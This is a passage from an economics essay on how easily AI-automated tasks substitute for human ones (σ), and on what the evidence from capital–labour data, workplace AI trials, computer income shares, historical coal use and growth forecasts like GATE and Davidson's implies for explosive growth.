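This continues until there are nine units of remote work. By then, every on-site worker is maintaining servers, so nobody produces the in-person service, and output is 10. More remote work adds nothing to output, and the elasticity drops from infinity to zero.

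| Units of remote work | Output predicted from the early data | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 101 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |

A thousandfold increase in remote work therefore raises output 5-fold rather than 500-fold. If all the displaced remote workers took on-site jobs, the limit would double to 10-fold.

The limit depends on how much on-site work the online service needs, which can't be inferred from the early data. Those data would be the same if the online service needed only 1% on-site work and the in-person service only 1% remote work, but output could then rise 50-fold.

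The result doesn't require perfect substitution between the services. If the elasticity between the two services is 10, Oberfield and Raval's formula gives a starting elasticity of 6.4 between remote and on-site work. A CES function with that constant elasticity predicts that a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output about 440-fold, but in the two-service economy, output could rise only 4.6-fold.

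This example shows that a high elasticity today is poor evidence for a 300-fold rise in output. Barnett's optimistic projection could still be right, since nobody knows how much on-site work the most digital parts of the economy would need. Capital–labour estimates have a similar weakness. Trammell and Korinek note that the substitution parameter between capital and labour, ρ, may be high when labour is abundant relative to capital and low when labour is scarce, or the reverse, and may also change over time. They still consider a constant elasticity below one a reasonable starting point, because estimates from many settings put ρ well below zero.

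### Which conversions are valid

A capital–labour elasticity can stand in for a task elasticity only under certain conditions:

| Measured elasticity | What a model can use it for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run capital–labour, whole economy | An upper limit on σ | Technology didn't cause the wage differences, and one σ applies to all tasks |
| Long-run capital–labour, whole economy | σ itself | As above, and firms didn't automate more tasks when wages rose |
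| Long-run capital–labour, whole economy | Substitution between equipment and all labour, including AI labour | AI does the kinds of work that people do now |
| Capital–labour within a factory | An upper limit on σ within that factory | As for the whole economy, but switching between products doesn't count |
| Remote and on-site work | Substitution between those two kinds of work | The amounts of work change, not just where people do it |

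All of these conversions become less reliable as the economy's mix of inputs moves further from the mix in the data, and in projections of explosive growth it moves very far.

GATE's default of 0.61 is a valid estimate of σ only if firms did not respond to past wage increases by automating. That seems unlikely over the long periods its source covers, so 0.61 is probably too high as a central estimate, though still possible. Jones and Tonetti use the data more carefully, but their 0.3 relies on the lowest of the main estimates and on Gechert and colleagues' choice of methods. If a single σ describes all tasks, the evidence against a σ of one or more is fairly strong. But it doesn't establish whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6, because a response in the automated share too small to measure would account for the whole difference.

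## Evidence from AI use within jobs

Researchers can observe tasks more directly inside a single job than in capital–labour data. They can log how long people spend on each task, randomly give some of them an AI tool, and see how their working week changes. The closest studies to this, from 2025 and 2026, don't estimate σ, but several measured part of what an estimate would need.

### How working time reveals σ

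Suppose a programmer divides her week between coding and everything else, and wants to get as much done as possible. The output of each task is her speed at it, A, times the hours she gives it, L. If the two tasks combine through a CES function, an extra hour of coding adds an amount proportional to a₁ × A₁^ρ × L₁^(ρ−1). She has the best split when an extra hour of other work would add the same. Solving for the hours gives:

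L₁/L₂ = constant × (A₁/A₂)^(σ − 1)

Time then follows the same rule as spending. When coding gets faster, it takes up less of the working week if σ is below one, the same amount if σ equals one, and more if σ is above one.

L₁/L₂ is also the odds of coding's time share, s/(1 − s), where s here means a share of time. Comparing the odds before and after AI arrives gives σ:

σ = 1 + (change in the log odds of the task's time share) / (log of the speed-up)

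Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week coding, and that share falls to 32% when coding becomes twice as fast. The ratio of coding time to other time falls from 0.67 to 0.47, a change of −0.35 in natural logarithms. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other tasks, is 1 − 0.35/0.69, or about 0.5. The programmer now writes 1.6 times as much code and does 13% more of everything else.

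The table shows the same job at other values of σ.

| σ | Coding's time share if twice as fast | Rise in job output | Coding's time share if ten times as fast | Rise in job output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 27% | 12% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 28% | 17% | 89% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 40% | 151% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 87% | 360% |

When coding becomes twice as fast, total output is nearly useless for estimating σ, because it rises by 25% at σ = 0 and by only 32% at σ = 1. The share of time spent on coding varies much more with σ, but the speed-up has to be fairly large for the difference to be detectable. If coding became only 10% faster, the time spent on it at σ = 0.3 and at σ = 0.6 would differ by about 16 minutes in a 40-hour week.

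### What could distort the estimate

The formula assumes that workers can choose their mix of work and that they choose the most productive one. The measured speed-up must account for time spent prompting, checking and correcting. Quality and the list of tasks must stay the same, and other tasks must not get faster unless the researcher measures by how much. Random assignment helps rule out other reasons for a change in the working week, but it doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

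Small failures matter a lot. In each row below, the true σ is 0.5 and the researcher believes that AI has doubled coding speed.

| What happens | Coding's recorded time share | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 32% | 0.5 |
| Targets for every task stay the same, and workers rest in the time they save | 25% | 0 |
| Workers use AI for only a quarter of their coding | 38% | 0.9 |
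| A fifth of coding time goes on checking AI output, which workers log as other work | 28% | 0.2 |

The second row is the most worrying because its estimate is zero whatever the true value of σ. If the time logs also count the breaks as other work, the estimate falls to −0.4, which is impossible in the model.

### A trial of AI in office software

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The software's logs recorded how workers spent their time over six months.

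Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Copilot cut this by 3.6 hours for those who used it in more than half of the weeks. They replied to about as many email threads as before, so they handled email roughly 1.4 times as fast.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives a σ of about −0.3 if people worked 40 hours a week and spent all the saved time on other tasks, and zero if they stopped working during the saved hours. Neither figure is a believable estimate of how well tasks substitute for each other in general, because the number of emails a person has to answer depends mostly on how many emails other people send, so being able to reply faster gives them little reason to write more replies.

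Meetings are harder to interpret. Workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, yet the time they spent in meetings didn't change. The formula predicts no change at σ = 1 if Copilot made meetings more productive, and at any σ if it didn't. Dillon and colleagues favour a third explanation, that workers changed what they could on their own but not what required colleagues' agreement. Time in recurring meetings didn't change either, and for the median participant only 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests instead that workers may have moved more work into meetings, such as brainstorming.

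It is also unclear how much the gains on email improved the rest of the job. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in longer blocks free of email, but the logs don't record what they produced in that time. They completed slightly more documents, but the increase could be due to chance.

The trial still suggests that the method is promising. With a speed-up of this size, weekly time spent on email would differ by about 50 minutes between a σ of 0.3 and a σ of 0.6, nearly twice the trial's standard error. An equally large trial might therefore produce a useful estimate if it studied a task that workers could choose to do more or less of and also measured the speed-up well.

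### Where the saved time goes

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. For each main task, respondents estimated how AI had changed their hours and output, with the level before AI set to 100. People who had used AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008.

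If workers could choose their mix of tasks freely and σ were between zero and one, people with larger speed-ups would both save more time on a task and produce more of it, so the correlation would be positive. A correlation near zero better fits Suh and Oh's explanation that many employees have fixed output quotas, so they finish the same work sooner and rest. But the survey relies on memory for both numbers, and memory errors would also push the correlation towards zero. Rest also seems to account for only part of the time saved, since leisure at work rose by 1.3 percentage points of users' time, which looks like less than half of what they saved.

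More than a third of users said their output had fallen. No value of σ can explain this, because a worker who is free to ignore a new tool can't lose output by having it. Some of these users said they weren't yet used to AI, and Suh and Oh's model also allows for the work of prompting, checking and coordinating with others.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a different pattern among Danish workers. It uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, such as software development, accounting and teaching. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that had become faster, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer). The formula predicts a move to other tasks when σ is below one,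 but the same move happens when there is no more of the first task to do. The answers don't include the number of hours moved, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change how many people they employed either.

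σ has almost nothing to do with why earnings stayed flat, so the result is little evidence of bottlenecks. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported an average time saving of 3%. If workers use the saved time productively, output rises by about 3% even when tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Earnings must therefore have stayed flat either because the saved time didn't become useful output or because employers didn't pay more for it. Humlum and Vestergaard point to modest productivity gains and weak links between productivity and pay.

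Workers spent some of the time they saved on overseeing AI and integrating it into their work. Of the new AI-related tasks they described, 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved integrating AI into the workplace. AI also created work for people who didn't use chatbots. One in ten teachers who had never used them reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A study that tracked only users' time would miss this extra work.

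Software developers may be the exception to the general pattern, in which tasks look like complements. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that developers with AI moved time from project management and coordination to core technical work. If AI mainly sped up coding and coding then took a larger share of their time, the formula gives a σ above one. Open-source developers also choose their mix of work more freely than most employees. But they may choose what they enjoy rather than what produces the most. AI may also have made some coordination unnecessary by answering questions that used to go to colleagues. In that case it sped up both kinds of work, and we don't know which it sped up more.

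The same review finds productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. Bottlenecks could explain the smaller gains in the field, but people there may also have used AI less or done harder work, since over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

### Productivity estimates that assume a value of σ

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 estimated how these bottlenecks could affect US productivity. It used a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and a similar number of records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Anthropic then combined the speed-ups within each occupation using a CES function and added up the results across occupations.

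| σ between tasks in an occupation | Added productivity growth a year, for ten years | After discounting for tasks at which AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| 1 | 1.8 points | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 points | Not reported |

The report chooses these values of σ rather than estimating them. It also assumes that time saved on a task turns into output, so it can't show whether gains on individual tasks raised the output of the whole job.

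Anthropic's treatment of σ = 0.5 is probably too pessimistic as well. Its formula weights each speed-up by the time the task used to take and combines the speed-ups with the exponent ρ, which amounts to holding each worker's split of time fixed. If workers can move time between tasks, the exponent should be σ − 1. Anthropic's exponent at σ = 0.5 is −1, which is the right exponent for these workers only when σ is zero, so the top row describes workers who can reallocate their time but whose tasks can't substitute for each other at all. In the earlier example with coding ten times as fast, Anthropic's formula gives a 56% rise in job output at σ = 0.5, whereas a programmer who could rearrange her week would get 89%.

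The choice of data matters even more than σ. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in its sample. Including tasks that appear as few as 15 times would raise the headline figure from 1.8 points to about 5. The data are also becoming outdated, because people increasingly give Claude long tasks to complete by itself. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

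### Tasks that depend on their neighbours

A CES function treats a job as a bundle of tasks that AI can speed up separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, a person has to check only the last result.

Suppose a job has three steps. A person can do each step in an hour, or spend 20 minutes asking AI to do it and checking the answer, and try again if it is wrong. The person can also have AI do all three steps in a chain and check only the final result, which again takes 20 minutes per attempt. If AI gets each step right half the time, checking every step is fastest, and the job takes two hours on average. The chain would take 160 minutes, because all three steps come out right only one time in eight. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking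 every step takes 67 minutes, but the chain takes 27.

In this example, better AI speeds up the job about fourfold. A model that treats the tasks as separate would have predicted less than a twofold speedup. A researcher who studied the job before the switch might attribute the small gains to a low σ, although the obstacle was the time spent checking.

The order of the steps also affects how long the job takes. If AI is 90% reliable but can do only two of the three steps, the job takes 85 minutes when those two are next to each other and 104 minutes when a human step separates them. For example, Demirer and colleagues note that a lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples in one block, while a tutor's preparation is interspersed with the student's responses.

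They tested these ideas on 872 US occupations, using a government list of about 18,000 tasks and Anthropic's data on which of them people give to Claude. The steps done by AI tend to be next to each other. People use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered, and AI is more likely to do a step where it also does the neighbouring ones. However, GPT-5-mini supplied the order of the steps, and the study did not measure how much any job produced. The tests support chaining as an account of where people use AI, but they don't show whether gains on individual steps raised the output of the whole job.

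*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason why early gains may be small. People may keep doing a task that AI could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks. A doctor who stopped reading scans might get worse at diagnosis. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. This effect would bias the two kinds of evidence in opposite directions. The small rise in output would look like a severe bottleneck, while the steady time share would look like a σ close to one.

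Workers may also use the time they save to do other work better rather than to do more of it. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Gans and Goldfarb. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one task done badly spoils the product. Automating one task lets the worker concentrate on the rest and do them better. Counts of emails or documents would not measure that gain.

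Cost is another explanation for limited gains. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that raising an AI system's accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost far more than making it good in the first place. Firms therefore often automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. Li and colleagues estimate that, for the computer vision tasks they studied, a typical firm would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11% of the labour cost.

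According to Li and colleagues' summary, Menaka Hampole and her co-authors found in employment data that firms wanted less labour when their workers' tasks were more exposed to AI on average. But when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, demand for labour could rise as workers moved to other tasks. This suggests that gains on some tasks make people more valuable at others, as complementarity predicts. The finding doesn't identify σ, because a firm's hiring also depends on how much more its customers buy when its prices fall.

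### From one job to the whole economy

Even a perfect estimate of σ for one job wouldn't be the σ that growth models need, because other people or suppliers can often work around a bottleneck that one worker or one factory can't.

Oberfield and Raval's formula for factories also works for jobs. Suppose the tasks that AI speeds up make up 80% of costs in some jobs and 20% in others, and spending is split equally between the two groups. The weight on demand, χ, is then 0.36. If each job needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the elasticity of demand is 2, the sector's elasticity of substitution is 0.72.

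Demirer and colleagues build on Houthakker's result about rigid factories with a model in which every firm needs manual work and AI-assisted work in fixed proportions. Because AI works better at some firms than at others, the economy as a whole can still behave as if the two kinds of work were partial substitutes. Demirer and colleagues chose a value of σ below one and then worked out how firms would have to differ to produce it, so the model doesn't predict how easily one kind of work replaces the other.

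Two other reasons suggest that estimates of substitutability within jobs will be too low for the whole economy. Employers tend to group tasks that go together into one job, so tasks within a job are probably stronger complements than tasks picked at random from the same industry. Studies also last months, while firms may take years to redesign jobs around what AI does well.

The combined elasticity can instead be lower than the elasticity within each job when products are as different as furniture and nursing care. In the example above, if customers' elasticity of demand between the two products were 0.2 and the elasticity within each job were 0.5, the combined elasticity would be about 0.39. An estimate from a single job is therefore most likely to understate σ for an industry whose firms sell similar products, and could overstate it for the economy as a whole.

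## Evidence from income shares, prices and past technologies

Official statistics don't record tasks, but they record how much income goes to computers, which have been getting cheaper for decades. If tasks are complements, a group of tasks that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of income, just as coding takes up less of a programmer's week once it gets faster.

Suppose a fixed group of tasks receives a share s of income, and its price falls by a factor of D relative to everything else. The CES function then gives:

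new s/(1 − s) = old s/(1 − s) × D^(σ − 1)

If the price falls tenfold, a share of 4.3% drops to 0.9% at σ = 0.3, drops to 2.8% at σ = 0.8, and does not change at σ = 1.

### Computers' share of income

In the official data that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business, computers' share of income rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. Jones and Tonetti note that a σ below one predicts this decline, and they give it as a second reason for their choice of σ, alongside the capital–labour estimates.

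The fall in computing's share from 4.3% to 3.0% supports a σ below one, but it is too small to fit a σ of 0.3. If computing became a hundred times cheaper relative to everything else, the fall implies a σ of 0.92. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have dropped below 0.2%.

The hundredfold figure is only an illustration. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) gives two measured rates. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, while information equipment became about 10% a year cheaper relative to other consumer purchases. The equipment price suits this test better because businesses pay for whole machines rather than raw arithmetic. It is only an approximation, though, because it is a consumer price. A 10% annual decline compounds to a 14-fold fall over 25 years, which gives a σ of 0.86.

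Nordhaus also compares prices with the shares of different assets in the capital stock and gives an example from consumer spending. The last column of the table assumes that the technology's uses stayed the same.

| Data | Change in share | Fall in relative price | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business computers since 2000, equipment price | 4.3% to 3.0% of income | 14-fold | 0.86 |
| Business computers since 2000, price of raw computation | 4.3% to 3.0% of income | 160-million-fold | 0.98 |
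| Computers in the capital stock, 2000–15 | Fell | Not given | 0.60 |
| Software in the capital stock, 2000–15 | Rose | Not given | 1.25 |
| Consumers' information equipment, ten years from 2000 | 2.0% to 2.6% of spending | 2.9-fold | 1.25 |

Some of these values imply a σ above one and others a σ below one. The result also depends on the starting date. Between the mid-1990s and 2000, computers got cheaper while their share of income rose, which on its own would imply a σ above one.

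### How new uses can hide a low σ

The calculation goes wrong if computers take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention typists and travel agents, whose work software now mostly does. If f is the fraction of tasks that computers do, and all tasks have equal weight, then:

s/(1 − s) = constant × f/(1 − f) × D^(σ − 1)

Computers' share rises as they are put to new uses and, when σ is below one, falls as they get cheaper. The table shows how far computers would have had to spread since 2000 to leave their share at 3.0% after a 14-fold price fall. The 2% starting point is arbitrary.

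| σ | Share of income with no new uses | Required rise in f/(1 − f) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 4.4-fold | From 2% of tasks to 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.6-fold | From 2% to 5% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 1.2-fold | From 2% to 2.3% |
| 0.86 | 3.0% | None | Stays at 2% |

All four rows fit the income data equally well. The first row requires f/(1 − f) to grow by about 6% a year, roughly twice the rate for all machines since 1950 in Jones and Tonetti's task data. That seems quite possible for computers. So the series is compatible with σ = 0.3, but it doesn't favour 0.3 over 0.8. If the prices are right, 0.86 is an upper limit for σ, because new uses can only have pushed the share up.

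Some of the decline may also reflect a move from hardware to software that does the same tasks, since software's share of the capital stock rose. A separate problem is that when a firm rents cloud computing, the accounts record it as buying a service and attribute the income from the machines to the cloud provider (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, *Is Software Eating the World?*). This roughly cancels out across the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti's series should not be much affected, but it biases estimates of σ downwards in the industries that use AI.

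AI itself is an extreme case of new uses distorting the test. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* reports an estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. Those figures imply that the price fell almost ninefold each year, and the formula gives a σ of about 1.4. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price fell much more slowly, by 38.5% a year (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%), which would put σ above 2.5. Neither value of σ is strong evidence about substitution between tasks, because most of the growth came from people using AI for things they hadn't used it for before.

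### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus examined whether the US economy was approaching a "singularity", which he defines as growth above 20% a year. In his model, information capital (computers and software) is a good substitute for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above one. As information capital gets cheaper, it replaces those inputs and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

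He derived six tests from this model. The results below come from his 2017 draft. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the same six for the final version, Nordhaus (2021), which also concluded that the singularity was not near. The lab now updates three of the tests every month.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital–labour elasticity above one | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
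| Productivity growth speeding up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but about 100 years away | Still rising |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, but over 100 years away | Rising |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, a sign of unmeasured progress | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

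The "100 years" figure is a straight-line extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

The reliability of that date depends on the model behind it. If σ is below one, cheaper machines can hold capital's share down until full automation is close. A rising share isn't enough to infer σ either, because fast automation can raise capital's share even when tasks are poor substitutes. Researchers also disagree about the expected sign of the fourth test. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, whereas the Stanford researchers think each machine would eventually produce so much more that the ratio of capital to output would fall.

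Nordhaus also looked at consumer demand, using 89 categories of US spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity somewhat below one. This slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The AI boom in the data up to 2026

The Stanford lab has added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab does not consider the evidence decisive overall.

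The "strong" rating is generous for these two indicators because the lab compares recent values with a range centred on the 2010 level of each indicator's trend. Both have long upward trends, and an indicator can get the top rating just by continuing to rise as it did before AI. Six of the twelve indicators reach at least the "mild" level, more than the two or three expected by chance if the indicators were independent, but they are not.

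Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell, and inferred that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth (Fortune, 2026). AI could be doing so in those industries without a visible effect on the national total, and a bottleneck account would predict rapid progress confined to one sector.

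Investment has changed far more than productivity. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises their projections as $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19% of US private fixed investment. Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

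This spending is evidence of the firms' expectations rather than the machines' future earnings. If σ is below one, the investment pays off only if new uses for AI arrive fast enough. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that information equipment's share of business equipment fell between 2000 and 2015 and has since returned to the level of the early 2000s. This mild rise is consistent with the investment either paying off or failing. Jones and Tonetti's income series relies on a 2024 source, so it misses most of the boom. A rise in computers' share of income over the next few years wouldn't refute a low σ, because the share also rose in the late 1990s and then fell.

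### When coal replaced land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of an economy escaping a bottleneck. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated British growth from centuries of data on wages, population, capital and land rents. Before 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because fewer people shared the same land. Productivity then improved for two centuries. Growth accelerated sharply around 1800, and wages rose more in the next 60 years than in the previous 200.

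Population and capital both grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and land rents much higher. Rents stayed almost flat, so land must have become less essential. The obvious explanation is coal, which supplied heat and, through the steam engine, mechanical power while using very little land. This fits Fernihough and O'Rourke's finding that being near a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750.

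On this reading, substitution away from land could have produced the take-off even without other productivity growth. AI might produce a similar take-off by allowing substitution away from labour, today's scarce input.

The coal case is weaker evidence for a high σ than it looks. Coal replaced wood and muscle power *within* the tasks of heating and driving machinery, but it didn't make extra heat a good substitute for food. An economy can therefore escape a bottleneck at any σ if a new technology can do the bottleneck task, as with full automation.

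There are other reasons for caution:

- Labour has far more uses than land had, so a single technology may not replace it in most of them.
- Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Land's importance was already shrinking when British growth took off.
- Demand for labour-intensive services such as health care grows as people get richer.
- British growth never came near 30% a year, so the episode was not explosive by Davidson's threshold.

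### The labour in AI's supply chain

One proposal for tracking a similar escape today is to measure how much labour AI depends on, including the labour used in everything from chip design and data-centre construction to electricity. If 30 cents of each dollar spent on an AI service go to the provider's own workers, 30 cents to its capital and 40 cents to suppliers, who pay half of that in wages, the labour share is 50%. If that share fell close to zero and AI also became most of the economy, output could grow almost independently of the number of workers.

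The Stanford lab tracks something close to this for electronics by tracing each dollar through the supply chain and adding up how much goes to capital. A value of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without labour. The measure has been flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet of a supply chain that runs without people. Electronics is only part of AI's supply chain, though, and nobody seems to have done the calculation for the whole chain.

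A low labour share could also be misleading. Suppose labour is only 10% of the chain's costs, and the machines expand tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. At σ = 0.8, output rises 7.4-fold and labour's share reaches 16%. At σ = 0.3, output rises only 2.6-fold and labour's share jumps to 96%, because the workers have become the bottleneck. The labour share therefore measures how much AI depends on labour at its present size, but is much less informative about what would happen if AI grew.

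### What σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8 predict for human work

The two values lead to different predictions about work that people still do. In the table, human and automated tasks each start at half of all spending. The price of automated tasks then falls by 90% relative to that of human tasks. People's productivity stays the same, so the price of a human task rises and falls with the wage.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.8 | Official US data |
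|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on human tasks | 83% | 61% | Consumer spending by category, income by industry |
| Amount bought of automated tasks relative to human ones | 2 times as much | 6.3 times as much | Inflation-adjusted output by industry |
| Wages and prices of human tasks, relative to average prices | 2.1 times as high | 2.8 times as high | Wages by occupation, consumer price indexes |
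| Share of spending on human tasks if machines also take over half of them | 63% | 35% | As in the first row |

Wages rise less at σ = 0.3, even if human work is the bottleneck, because people can't shift much of their consumption towards what has become cheap. Their cost of living therefore falls less, but workers get a larger share of total income.

Predicted prices differ much more across values of σ for a given increase in automated output. To sell ten times as much automated output relative to human output, its relative price has to fall about 18-fold at σ = 0.8 and more than 2,000-fold at σ = 0.3. If σ is low, the prices of automated services should therefore collapse as supply grows.

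Total spending is hard to use as evidence because, as the last row shows, a σ of 0.3 with further automation gives 63%, almost the same as a σ of 0.8 without it. A useful test would follow specific services that people keep providing, such as childcare, and compare them with services whose automated share stays roughly constant. It would also have to separate the effects of prices and rising incomes, since richer people buy more health care whatever σ is.

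Wages by occupation are harder to interpret than spending. If displaced workers can easily become carers, carers' wages won't rise much faster than anyone else's, even when care is the bottleneck. In early payroll data from the Stanford lab's sample, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. But AI could replace people within those occupations at any σ, so we can't tell from employment alone which of the two values is right.

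If automated tasks started with half of all spending, their prices fell by 10% a year and no more tasks were automated, human tasks' share of spending would reach 59% after five years at σ = 0.3 and 53% at σ = 0.8. National statistics could detect a gap that size. But AI's share of spending is still far below half, so for now any such signal would have to come from individual industries where AI already does a large part of the work.

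## Forecasts that treat the elasticity as uncertain

Existing data aren't enough to distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.8. Running a growth model only at a best guess between them would give a misleading forecast, because output rises more and more steeply as σ increases. The average outcome over several plausible values of σ can be far above the outcome at the average σ.

### Averaging over σ

Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so its mean is 0.5. The table applies the formula for a single wave of automation in which displaced workers stay idle. The median outcome is the one at σ = 0.5.

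| Cost share of the automated tasks | Machines | Median rise in output | Mean rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Infinitely productive | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| One third | Ten times as productive | 1.43-fold | 1.46-fold |
| 95% | Infinitely productive | 20-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 95% | Ten times as productive | 6.9-fold | 6.0-fold |

In the third row, the possible outcomes are 2.7-fold, 20-fold and 8,000-fold, and the 8,000-fold outcome accounts for 99.7% of the mean. It is the least believable of the three because it requires almost unlimited machine output. If machines are only ten times as productive, that outcome shrinks to 8.5-fold and the mean drops below the median. If machines are infinitely productive, even a one-in-a-million chance that σ is at least one makes the mean infinite.

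Annual growth rates show how much this could mislead. Over 30 years, the three outcomes are equivalent to growth of 3.4%, 10.5% and 35% a year. The mean outcome, a 2,700-fold rise, is equivalent to 30% a year, which just reaches Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, although two of the three cases fall far short of it. Averaging the three growth rates instead gives 16%.

Forecasts are more useful when they report the result at each value of the elasticity σ, the median result with a range, and the chance of specific outcomes, such as a one-in-three chance that growth exceeds 30%. These summaries don't change much if the most extreme case becomes ten times larger.

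Forecasts that treat the elasticity, σ, as uncertain still depend on how the forecaster distributes probability over it. GATE accepts values of ρ from −5 to −0.2, which correspond to a σ of 0.17 to 0.83. If every σ in that range is equally likely, the median is 0.5. If every ρ is equally likely, the median σ is only 0.28. Automating 95% of the economy raises output 20-fold at a σ of 0.5, but only about 3-fold at 0.28. Both choices look neutral, so forecasters have to justify whichever one they make.

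### Random draws in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model treats substitution as one of many uncertain inputs. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range between a value that slows the transition to advanced AI and a value that speeds it up. Half of the probability lies on each side of his best guess, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. His best guess for ρ is negative, and a logarithmic range can't cross zero, so under this rule ρ is negative in every run and the elasticity σ is always below one.

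In the median run reported in *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, growth in world output takes 2.4 years to rise from 5% to 20% a year. One run in ten takes less than 0.7 years, and one in ten takes more than 12.2. The mean is 4.7 years, almost twice the median, because a few runs take decades.

These results combine uncertainty about every input, so they don't show how much of the spread comes from σ. Davidson separately ranked the inputs by changing one at a time and holding the rest fixed, and research bottlenecks came sixth. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of his report, objects that such a ranking can mislead if an input's effect depends on the values of the others. It asks for each input's average effect across many values of the others, and for the effects of pairs of inputs.

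That objection applies especially to σ, which matters far more when machines do nearly all the work. σ would rank as a minor input in a test with little automation but near the top in one with nearly full automation.

Davidson also redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, because that conflicted with what people could already see. Doing so lowered the median FLOP gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. A similar check could rule out values of σ that imply impossible past price changes or income shares.

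### GATE's presets

GATE's uncertainty option covers the automation curve but not σ, so a user who doubts the default σ has to change it by hand and rerun the model.

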